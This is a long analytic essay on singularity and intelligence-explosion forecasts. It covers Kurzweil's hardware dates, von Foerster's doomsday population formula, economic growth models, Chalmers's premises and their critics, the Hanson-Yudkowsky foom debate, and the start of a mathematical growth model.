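Kurzweil's 2005 book dates the singularity by comparing the computing capacity of machines with that of human brains. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument. Kurzweil estimates the combined capacity of all living human brains at about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second, or 10<sup>16</sup> for each of ten billion people. He expects $1,000 to buy that much capacity by the mid-2040s. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computers, a billion times as much, each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil thinks this is enough for a profound and disruptive change in human capability.

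AI Impacts asks why a singularity should require machines a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. On Kurzweil's own figures, the new machines built each year will match all of humanity in the early 2030s, and he gives no clear reason why that would be too little. His 2045 date therefore combines a forecast of when a certain amount of hardware will exist with a guess about how much hardware would transform the world.

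The 2029 date depends more on software, since cheap hardware is not enough if nobody knows what to run on it. Kurzweil expected that knowledge to come from studying the brain. He argued that scanners were doubling their resolution every year and that researchers were quickly turning scans into working models. He concluded that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince people in conversation that it is human. AI Impacts objects that he never compares the speed of this progress with that of hardware progress, so it is unclear why the software should be ready on time.

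Kurzweil called reverse engineering the brain the most compelling route to human-level AI, but engineers did not build today's leading AI systems by copying scanned brains. Their methods are much closer to a suggestion he made in 2001, to train massive neural networks and have computers read all the world's literature. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, he will have been right about the date but wrong in how he ranked the routes.

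In his second book on the subject, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he keeps both dates, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*. He said in an interview about the book, BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, that 2029 was beginning to look conservative. But PC Gamer quotes him as saying that AI may need a few more years to surpass the best humans at a few key skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays. In October 2025, he told an audience that intelligence would expand a millionfold by 2045 as people merged with AI, according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him elsewhere as promising a billionfold increase by the same year.

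Hardware has fallen behind Kurzweil's forecasts. According to the blog post *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), the best machine in his own data for 2023 delivered about a hundredth of the 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second that he had forecast for $1,000. His fitted curve reaches that lower speed in late 2016, so hardware was six or seven years late. Even if speed per dollar doubled every year from 2023, it would reach only about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> by 2045, more than 200,000 times short of the 10<sup>26</sup> in his original calculation. His 2024 book makes no numerical forecast of this kind, according to the post. That calculation needs faster-than-exponential growth to reach the singularity by 2045, but in an interview with BBC Science Focus, Kurzweil illustrates the growth of technology with the series "1, 2, 4, 8", which is ordinary exponential growth.

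Assessments of Kurzweil's wider record differ. He claims 86 per cent accuracy for 147 predictions, according to the podcast network TWiT. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports a harsher assessment by volunteers from LessWrong. Of 172 claims he made in 1999 about 2009, they judged 42 per cent true and 46 per cent false. Of 105 claims about 2019, they judged 24 per cent true and 67 per cent false. Many of the claims that failed for 2009 had come true by 2020, though, so he was often right about the direction and too optimistic about the speed. The economist John Quiggin, reposting his 2005 review of Kurzweil as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), jokes that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always twenty years away. This is a little unfair to Kurzweil, who has kept his predicted date of 2029 since 1999, so his prediction can soon be checked.

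### A population due to become infinite

Extending a curve has gone wrong before, in a case where the numbers are easy to check. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a formula to 24 estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years:

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)<sup>0.99</sup>

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The curve is a hyperbola. As *t* approaches 2026.87, the denominator shrinks to zero and the population goes to infinity. That date is Friday, 13 November 2026, which the three of them called "doomsday". They wrote that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. The exact day was a joke, and their estimate had an uncertainty of five and a half years either way.

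They chose this curve because people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming its environment. Among animals in a crowded habitat, competition slows growth as numbers rise. If the human growth rate instead rises roughly in proportion to the population, the population follows a hyperbola, on which each doubling takes about half the time that remains.

In 1960, 66.87 years remained. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives about 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by that gives 2.79 billion. In 2020, 6.87 years remained, and the same calculation gives 26.6 billion.

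| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | about 7.8 billion |
| 2024 | 63 billion | about 8 billion |

(The actual figures for 1960 and 2024 are those in Grunge's *Why 2026 Will Be The End Of World, According To This Scientist* (2024).)

The formula stayed accurate for a surprisingly long time. Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987, and the mathematician Brad Willms found that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, about halfway to doomsday (Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*). IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts the turning point at about 1993, and the modelling post *End of the world in 2026?* puts it at about 2000. These dates conflict less than they seem to, because growth can slow for some years before the total drops visibly below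 the curve.

*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the formula's failure to its lack of a resource limit. That would explain why no population can follow the formula to the end, but not why the human population stopped following it when it did, since people were not running out of food in the 1990s. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) gives a better account. The population had grown because medicine, hygiene and food production kept more children alive, not because parents were having more. As child mortality fell and contraception and city life spread, families chose to have fewer children. The global birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960, and the United Nations expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

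Biology would have ended this hyperbolic growth soon afterwards anyway. The formula requires the population to be growing by about 14 per cent a year in 2020. Since women of childbearing age are roughly a quarter of humanity, more than half of them would have had to give birth that year. Hyperbolic growth requires a feedback loop that keeps speeding up, and human generations can't shrink from decades to days.

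### Economic versions of the argument

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbola a firmer basis. A larger population has more people to come up with useful ideas, and everyone can use an idea without using it up, so a larger population should improve its technology faster. For most of history, better technology produced more food, which supported more people. If technology grows at a rate proportional to population, and population keeps pace with technology, then the growth rate of population is proportional to its size, which is nearly von Foerster's equation. Ord reports that Kremer found roughly this pattern over the last million years. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the largest, Eurasia and Africa together, was the most technologically advanced, and small Tasmania was far behind. This supports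 the mechanism, although the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals.

Kremer's model explains both the growth and the break because in it fertility falls once people become rich enough. The loop from people to ideas to more people stopped when extra income no longer led to extra children. AI could restore the loop, because a company that earns more from better AI can buy more computers and run more copies of its AI researchers without waiting a generation. The historical data are therefore somewhat relevant to AI, but only if machines can do the work of the people in the model.

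Hanson divides the same history into three periods, hunting, farming and industry, each with its own fairly steady exponential growth. The world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The shift to farming sped up growth about 250 times, and the shift to industry about 67 times. If another shift of similar size occurred, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. *Halfway to the Singularity* presents this as a transformation comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. However, two earlier shifts are a very small sample, and they don't show when a third would come.

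If growth follows a smooth hyperbola, the growth rate should already be rising before a singularity, but on Hanson's view it can stay flat for a long time and then jump. A slow decade is therefore weak evidence against his view.

William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in economics for work on climate change, looked for early signs in the economic data. His 2015 paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* argues that a singularity driven by computing needs information and machines to substitute easily for everything else, especially labour. If they do, several trends should be visible:

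- **Spending** should shift towards the goods that computing makes cheaper. On the whole it had not.
- **Productivity** should grow faster and faster. It had not.
- **Capital's share of income** should rise at the expense of wages. It had risen.
- **The ratio of capital to output** should climb at an increasing rate. It had not.
- **Information technology** should make up a growing share of all capital. It did.

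Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Extending even the two favourable trends put it around a century away. His data predate today's AI systems, so they can't show what those systems will do, but they are strong evidence against Kurzweil's claim that a general acceleration was already under way. The productivity figures in *Halfway to the Singularity* also support Nordhaus's conclusion. American productivity rose by 112 per cent between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73 per cent between 1985 and 2019. Growth in the economy as a whole slowed over those seventy years, even though computing power per dollar increased enormously.

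### Where critics think the curve fails

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with growth curves, argues that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. He says real growth follows an S-curve, and the part that seems about to explode is often near the middle. His examples include world population and American oil production. Kurzweil replies that single technologies do level off, but successors take over. The oil example supports Kurzweil. Production peaked in 1970 and declined for decades, then passed the old record after drillers learned to extract oil from shale. However, the shale boom shows only that a successor can arrive. This one took more than forty years, and a forecast that gives a date needs successors to arrive promptly every time.

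Besides the computers, Kurzweil charts historical milestones such as the first cells, the first tools and the printing press, plotting how long ago each happened against the time until the next. The intervals get steadily shorter. Modis, whose own list of milestones Kurzweil used, also objects that choosing them is subjective. Kurzweil answers that he combined lists from many authors and found the same pattern, but authors who all know recent history best will all include too much of it.

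Another problem with that chart is that its points must slope towards shorter waits as they approach the present, because each wait has to end by the present. An event 1,000 years ago can't be followed by a wait of more than 1,000 years. A scholar in 1500 who made the same chart with the events he thought important would probably have found history accelerating towards 1500. The chart of computers does not have this fault, because speed per dollar can be measured.

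Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen attacked the software half of the argument in a 2011 article with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They described a "complexity brake": the more scientists understand a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, so progress slows. Faster computers don't remove this brake. AI Impacts regards the disagreement over how fast this understanding grows as central. Kurzweil replied that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen supposed, since the genome that specifies it would compress to about 50 million bytes. That reply is weak, because a short recipe can produce something very hard to understand. A better reply is that engineers have built capable AI without first understanding the brain, and often without understanding in detail how their own systems work. Allen's brake may still slow AI research if good ideas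 become harder to find, but limited understanding of the brain has not held AI back as he expected.

The remaining objection is that we can't tell from a trend when it will end. Ord explains that, as with Sandberg's inflection point, whatever eventually stops the growth is too small to notice early in the curve. He still thinks such models can be useful. In his view, a model succeeds if it fits well over a limited range and explains why growth is fast there, even though growth never becomes infinite as the model predicts.

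Kurzweil could answer that he does have a mechanism, since better tools help to make better tools, and that the trend has already survived four changes of technology. Von Foerster and his colleagues also had a mechanism, human cooperation, and they pointed out that their formula had held through several technological revolutions over two thousand years, far longer than Kurzweil's century of computers. The formula failed within about forty years of publication because it treated falling death rates and steady birth rates as one number, and then the birth rates changed. Kurzweil's curve also combines the ingenuity of engineers, the money that companies are willing to spend, and the physical room left for improvement, which could change independently. A forecaster who wants to know whether the curve will continue has to study each of them separately.

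## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Unlike Kurzweil's dates, which depend on a curve continuing, Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines repeatedly designing better machines. Good thought the explosion would unquestionably follow, but critics have since disputed almost every step of his argument. Different critics dispute different steps, so a strong reply to one often doesn't answer the others.

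In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, wrote the argument out as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is his name for superintelligence, which he suggests should be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. In plain words, the argument runs:

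1. Human-level AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. If human-level AI exists, AI above the human level will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI above the human level exists, AI far above it will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore superintelligence will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. These timescales are far more cautious than those of Good, Vinge or Kurzweil. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

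A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban on the research, or a lack of interest. Chalmers doesn't count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the premises true by definition. If a machine tries as hard as it can to design a better one and fails because the problem is too difficult, the difficulty is not a defeater, and the failure counts against the third premise.

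Chalmers has two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts follow physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster. The evolutionary argument is weaker. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would still see that it had evolved. Our existence is therefore poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. In *The Singularity*, his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his first article, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument only a secondary role.

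The second premise depends on how people make the first human-level AI. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but practice doesn't let parents have more intelligent children. Brain simulation has a similar limitation, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is more promising because engineers who have trained one system can usually improve the learning method or extend the training. Chalmers calls methods that can be improved in this way extendible. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, so if human-level AI does too, the second premise seems fairly likely to hold.

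Most of the debate is therefore about the third premise. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, and he directs nearly all his criticism at the growth supposed to follow.

### Gains that keep pace and gains that shrink

Chalmers supports the third premise by making the repetition in Good's reasoning explicit. He starts with the first system that is both above the human level and more intelligent than its creators, and calls the size of its advantage over them δ. If every system in the series can create a successor better than itself by at least δ, the series keeps rising and reaches superintelligence after enough generations. Chalmers justifies this assumption with the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent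 systems.

A made-up example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that intelligence can be measured by a single score, that the best human scores 100, and that superintelligence begins at 10,000. The first machine scores 110. In the first case, every later generation also gains 10 per cent. In the second, which Chalmers gives as an example of how the thesis might fail, the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on. In the third, the gain shrinks more slowly, and equals 10 per cent divided by the generation number.

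| Generation | Gain stays at 10% | Gain halves each time | Gain is 10% ÷ generation number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 | 124.8 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 | 133 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 | 155 |

The machines pass 10,000 in the 49th generation if their gains stay steady. But if the gains halve with each generation, recursive self-improvement can continue forever without an explosion, because the machines never reach 122.

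The last column shows a less familiar case, in which the gains also shrink every time but the score eventually passes any number. However, the score takes about 620 generations to double and about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> to reach 10,000. It would therefore be enough for a critic to show that the gains shrink fairly quickly, without proving that intelligence has an upper limit.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, raised the halving case in his commentary on Chalmers. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude it, since each step in his series must be at least δ. This is logically correct, but a critic can still say that no such series will exist. Chalmers accepted that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he called it a "mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

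His own evidence for the thesis is thin. He expects a 10 per cent increase in ability to lead to breakthroughs that make the next increase larger still, but his only example is Turing. He says Turing had a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person, yet designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that large gains would continue through dozens of generations. He also points out that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing, but they didn't design computers. Turing's machines also had no design ability, so they aren't evidence about a series in which each designer builds the next. Both criticisms seem right. They don't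 show that the thesis is false, but Turing's example gives very little reason to believe it.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences tested the form of the argument with a parody. If we taught someone to surpass every existing teacher, this "superteacher" could train even better teachers, since teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, and Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that the pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. AI design is different because designers can change the learner's "brain" as well as the lessons. But the parody shows that Good's reasoning is not enough without some evidence about the activity it is applied to.

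### A more cautious version

Muehlhauser and Salamon defend three claims. The first is that there is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100. The second is that, if they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. The third is that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit them enormously.

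Chalmers argues that an intelligence explosion *will* happen unless something interferes, while Muehlhauser and Salamon make claims only about probability. To reject their second claim, a critic has to show that an explosion is unlikely, which is harder than finding a gap in a proof. Their argument also doesn't depend on a thesis about every possible increase in intelligence. It rests largely on the practical advantages of software over brains, since people can copy software, edit it and give it more hardware. A laboratory with one machine that does research as well as a good human scientist could soon have thousands of them, even if none were better than the first.

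This caution makes the claims vague. "Substantial" and "good" could mean 10 per cent or 60 per cent, and a reader can't easily tell what evidence would prove the claims wrong. The vagueness may matter less for a decision about safety, because even a 10 per cent chance of losing everything would justify a great deal of preparation. The third claim is meant to supply this reason for preparing, and it has no counterpart among Chalmers's premises. He discusses separately how people might make a good outcome more likely, and he doesn't try to settle whether the explosion would be good or bad.

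### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

The calculations in the table depend on the assumption that intelligence can be expressed as a number. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, rejected this assumption in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems in particular surroundings, so a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not manage an octopus's life very well. He also argued that much of human intelligence is outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, so a brilliant person who grew up alone in a forest would invent very little. No individual human has ever designed something more intelligent than a human. Civilisation may do it, but only through the work of billions of people over many generations.

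If Chollet is right, improving a machine's "brain" would soon bring little gain because its surroundings would become the limit. A single machine can't quickly improve those.

Chalmers had already offered an answer to the objection about a single quantity. He says the argument doesn't need the concept of intelligence if it starts from some self-amplifying ability *G*, where a system with more *G* is proportionately better at creating systems with *G*. Programming might be such an ability. The argument also requires that a large enough increase in *G* increases some other ability *H* that people care about. If programming ability explodes and scientific ability rises with it, the result is as dramatic as before, without anyone having to define general intelligence. Chollet's later work also narrows the dispute over measurement. In 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence as the efficiency with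 which a system learns new skills, so he evidently thinks some comparisons between systems make sense.

This reformulation succeeds, but it weakens the conclusion because the explosion now covers only abilities that rise with *G*. Chalmers admits that the link to *G* is more plausible for doing science than for being happy, and that it may be weak for wisdom. A machine could become extraordinarily good at writing software while improving much less at persuading voters or running a chemical plant.

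Chalmers replied to similar objections about the body and culture by saying that engineers can supply both. They can give an AI a robot body, surround it with other AI systems or simulate an entire environment. That answers the claim that a machine without a culture could never be intelligent, but it doesn't really answer Chollet's point about pace, because culture, experiments and institutions all take time. Yudkowsky's published reply to Chollet compared humans with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee that grows up in a human family, with all the advantages of human culture, doesn't become a scientist, so the brain must matter a great deal. Chollet and Yudkowsky can both be right, because human achievements required the brain and culture together. For most of the species' history, people with modern brains lived by hunting and gathering.

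### Improvement that levels off

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argued in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017) that machines could keep improving themselves without causing an intelligence explosion. A system might get better at a task without getting any better at improving its own performance. He also expected diminishing returns, as in the middle column of the table, and noted that some computing problems become harder so quickly as they grow that faster machines hardly help. If every extra item in a problem doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time.

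A good answer to the point about hard problems is that, for most purposes, a machine only has to find better solutions than people do. Nobody has found the best move in every chess position, and perhaps nobody ever will, but computers still beat every human player. A machine that designs AI systems doesn't need to find the best possible design either.

Diminishing returns are a more serious obstacle, and Chalmers agrees that they may be the most serious of this kind. He has three replies. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped just below the highest possible intelligence. A designer can jump to a very different design that looks promising, while evolution has to reach it through small steps that each work. And if intelligence did level off not far above ours, faster thinking could still provide much of the remaining gain in ability. In his 2012 reply he imagines a being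 that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, achieved in about five years with hundreds of brilliant people. He thinks such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs.

The coincidence reply is the best of the three, though it supports less than it seems to. If progress levels off, an intelligence explosion is still possible with a ceiling at ten thousand times human ability, but not with one at 1.2 times. Evolution probably did stop far below the limit, since a brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts. But a high limit doesn't make improvement easy. The machines in the last column of the table have no limit and still barely improve.

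The Manhattan Project example also leaves out that the scientists spent much of those years waiting for factories to produce uranium and plutonium, which would have taken just as long for a faster thinker.

### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and slow growth

Thorstad adds evidence from economics to Walsh's suspicion. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drug approvals in the United States in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put in far more effort, as research became eighteen times less productive. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove the problem, because easy discoveries would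 be scarce for AI too.

He is probably right that ideas get harder to find, and many people who believe in an explosion accept it too. An explosion depends on whether the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. The chip figures are less discouraging on this point than they first appear. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million, while the effort required for each doubling rose only eighteenfold. More transistors did not automatically mean more researchers in those years, but they could if AI did the research, and then even a small part of the gain might supply the extra effort. Whether it would depends on the returns to research, which economists have tried to estimate.

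Thorstad's next objection is that a single bottleneck can limit the speed of a whole process. If nine-tenths of the running time is cut to almost nothing, the process becomes only about ten times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. Designing an AI may be quick, but somebody also has to mine the materials, build the chip factories and generate the electricity.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, puts numbers on one bottleneck, the time that experiments take. In his model an agent has a pool of ideas, of which a fraction *r* are any good, and it tests them one at a time. An agent of intelligence β picks the best idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random, so the chance that its next test succeeds is

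β + (1 − β)*r*

If one idea in a hundred is good, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds about 90 per cent of the time and one with β = 0.1 about 11 per cent, so the better agent makes progress roughly eight times as fast. However rare good ideas are, it can never be more than nine times as fast, the ratio of the two values of β. In his simulations, even an agent that always chose perfectly took 902 units of time to make every available discovery when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when tests were about a hundred times faster.

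The ceiling comes mostly from how Luuk sets up the model. His agents can choose better experiments, but they can't invent cheaper ones or replace them with calculation, and a clever researcher would try both. The model is more persuasive about delays, because if an important test takes a month, nobody can have the result tomorrow. Luuk grants that purely digital work largely escapes the limit. AI research is mostly digital, although training a large model can take months and every laboratory has a limited number of chips. His argument is stronger against the claim that a new superintelligence would master nanotechnology in a week than against the claim that software could improve itself quickly.

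Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows slowly compared with the resources that go into it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Chips now have 33 million times as many transistors as in 1972, and Thorstad asks in what sense computers could have become 33 million times more intelligent.

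The example of games is weaker than it looks because it depends on how skill is measured. Chess and Go players are usually rated in Elo points, and every 400 points of advantage multiplies the expected ratio of the players' scores by ten. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and neither scale is obviously the true measure of skill. Chalmers warned that for any measure on which his argument works, there will almost certainly be a stretched or squeezed version on which it fails. The same is true of Thorstad's argument, so choosing a scale can't settle the dispute for either side. Asking how long a machine takes to produce a better one, and whether that time is getting shorter, avoids much of the difficulty.

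Thorstad and Chalmers are also arguing about different speeds. Thorstad disputes the claim that machines will *quickly* become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he treats ordinary exponential growth as often too slow to qualify as an explosion. He calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Twenty years is well within the "decades" that Chalmers allows for the third premise. Many of the delays Thorstad describes, such as the time needed to build a factory, would rule out superintelligence within days but are compatible with Chalmers's forecast. Thorstad's evidence that returns shrink counts against both forecasts.

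Thorstad says that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its supporters haven't supplied it. That is a fair demand of anyone confident that an explosion will happen. It is less effective against Muehlhauser and Salamon, who claim only a good chance of one, and it gives no reason to be confident that an explosion won't happen.

### One project or a whole economy

None of these premises settles whether one machine would far outpace everything else or thousands of organisations would improve together. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for, and again in person in 2011. Yudkowsky's institute collected the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local explosion.

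Yudkowsky thought that a single project, perhaps a small one, could find the right design and overtake the rest of the world. Luuk quotes him as writing in 2008 that self-improvement, once past a critical point, would reach superintelligence in "weeks or less". Yudkowsky argued that people have improved their tools and knowledge for thousands of years, but always with the same brains. An AI that could rewrite its own way of thinking would improve the thing that makes the improvements, so past rates of progress would be a poor guide to its progress.

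Hanson's own forecasts allowed for extremely fast growth, but he expected the whole economy to share it. In his view, capability comes mostly from having many useful pieces of knowledge, and no single group discovers more than a few of them. Firms buy, license, copy and steal the rest. A project that kept to itself would therefore fall behind projects that traded. Earlier jumps in growth were a little uneven. Britain gained an advantage by industrialising first, but it never came close to leaving the rest of the world helpless.

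One of their test cases was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in California developed the computer mouse and early forms of hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart hoped his team would use its tools to make better tools, and so on. Hanson asked why, if such loops are so powerful, the laboratory hadn't pulled far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that the loop was too weak. A mouse speeds up a small part of an engineer's work but doesn't change the engineer's brain. This is a reasonable reply, but if the only relevant cases are systems that redesign their own thinking, then Engelbart isn't evidence for either side, and there were no relevant cases in 2008.

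Yudkowsky looked for evidence in human evolution instead. He developed the idea in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which *New report*, the post announcing it, presents as a more compact successor to the debate. Its main question is how much ability an investment in thinking yields, whether a mind can reinvest that ability in becoming smarter, and whether the process then fades or grows explosively. Brains use a lot of energy, and large ones make birth dangerous, so natural selection favours a larger brain only while the extra tissue improves survival and reproduction enough to outweigh these disadvantages. Brains would have stopped growing early if those benefits had fallen off sharply, but they roughly tripled in size over about three million years. Yudkowsky concludes that the benefit of additional brain was rising, presumably because evolution was also finding better ways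 to wire it.

The argument from human evolution makes clever use of limited evidence, and it does count against the view that intelligence runs into sharply diminishing returns just above the level of a chimpanzee. It is much less informative about levels above humans. Reproductive success is also not the same as intelligence. If people competed mainly with other people, the advantage of a slightly better brain could have far outweighed its drawbacks even when the absolute gain in ability was small, much as a peacock benefits from a tail slightly longer than its neighbour's. And our ancestors did not design their children's brains, so evolution provides no direct evidence about the loop of self-improvement.

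In his commentary on Chalmers, Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He argued that IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade and culture had been developing too, so intelligence would eventually become enormous anyway. Chalmers replied that three points a decade adds up to only 90 points in three centuries, which might produce remarkable people but nothing like the difference between a mouse and a human. Hanson had the stronger argument, because without deadlines almost any steady improvement eventually leads to superintelligence.

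### What deep learning has changed

Deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, became the leading approach to AI only after the 2008 debate, and neither man had predicted its course. Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be emulations of human brains, which are still a distant prospect. Yudkowsky expected a carefully designed seed AI, but today's systems were not developed that way.

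Yudkowsky's view has held up better on some points. Networks of similar design, trained in similar ways, can translate, write software and prove theorems, so engineers did not have to assemble general ability from thousands of specialised programs or enter the world's knowledge by hand. In 2017 he pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero that learned Go without human games and within days surpassed the program that had beaten one of the world's best players. He took this as a sign that a simple method could quickly overtake human ability without help from the wider economy. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow game, and that a good method for it is weak evidence about the variety of tasks in an economy.

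The development of language models fits Hanson's view better. Most of their knowledge comes from text written by an entire civilisation, and they need data centres that no small group could afford. Several companies also develop models of comparable ability. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) lists five at the frontier: xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their methods spread as researchers change jobs and publish papers, and rivals can train cheaper models on the output of better ones.

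Some critics go further and say that progress in deep learning disproves the whole idea. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that progress from 2012 to 2025 was smooth, with no sign of the sudden bend that an explosion would produce. But he calculated the smooth line in his chart from the growth of computing power, not from measurements of what AI systems could do. His formula assumes that more computing lowers a model's error in a regular way, so the line would have been smooth whatever had happened. He also reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose almost fivefold. But MMLU is scored out of 100, so models that already score around 90 can't gain another 16 points.

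His better argument is that, up to November 2025, people had conceived every major advance in the design of these systems, and experiments in self-improvement had levelled off after a cycle or two. If that is accurate, the loop had not yet started. But it doesn't show what would happen, or how fast, once machines do most of the research.

AI researchers disagree about that next stage. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as a natural result of automating AI research, but those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers may be better informed because they see unpublished results, but they may also be biased because they chose to work on the technology and often stand to profit from it. The interviews don't show which explanation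 is right. They also don't represent the whole profession, since the team invited 182 people and looked for many of them among researchers who had already published on self-improvement.

Hanson's forecast depends on firms selling or leaking what they discover, but 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable systems for internal coding and research. The most common reason was that releasing such a model would help competitors. Several added that chips used to serve customers can't also be used for research. If they are right, a company could use its best model to build a better one while everyone else worked with last year's. That is closer to what Yudkowsky feared, though on a far larger scale than he had imagined. Those who expected public release mostly gave financial reasons. A start-up founder said that the laboratories have to raise another $20 billion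 every year and must show investors growing revenue to do it. On that view, the cost of training, which ruled out the small project in a basement, will also push the large companies to sell what they build.

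## The mathematics of runaway self-improvement

Thorstad's objection leaves open whether AI researchers would multiply faster than new ideas get harder to find. Most recent models of an intelligence explosion start from a short equation that makes this comparison exact.

### One equation and three kinds of growth

Let *A* be some measure of how good AI systems are. In the equation, the speed at which *A* rises depends on how high *A* already is:

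d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*<sup>*p*</sup>

Here *t* is time in years, *k* scales the speed of improvement, and the exponent *p* determines how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. Doubling *A* doubles the speed when *p* is 1, multiplies it by 1.74 when *p* is 0.8, and multiplies it by 2.3 when *p* is 1.2.

Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.693 a year, so that *A* doubles every year when *p* is 1.

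| Years | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 4 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 14 | 32 | about 370 |
| 7 | 30 | 128 | over 40 million |
| 10 | 77 | 1,024 | no value |

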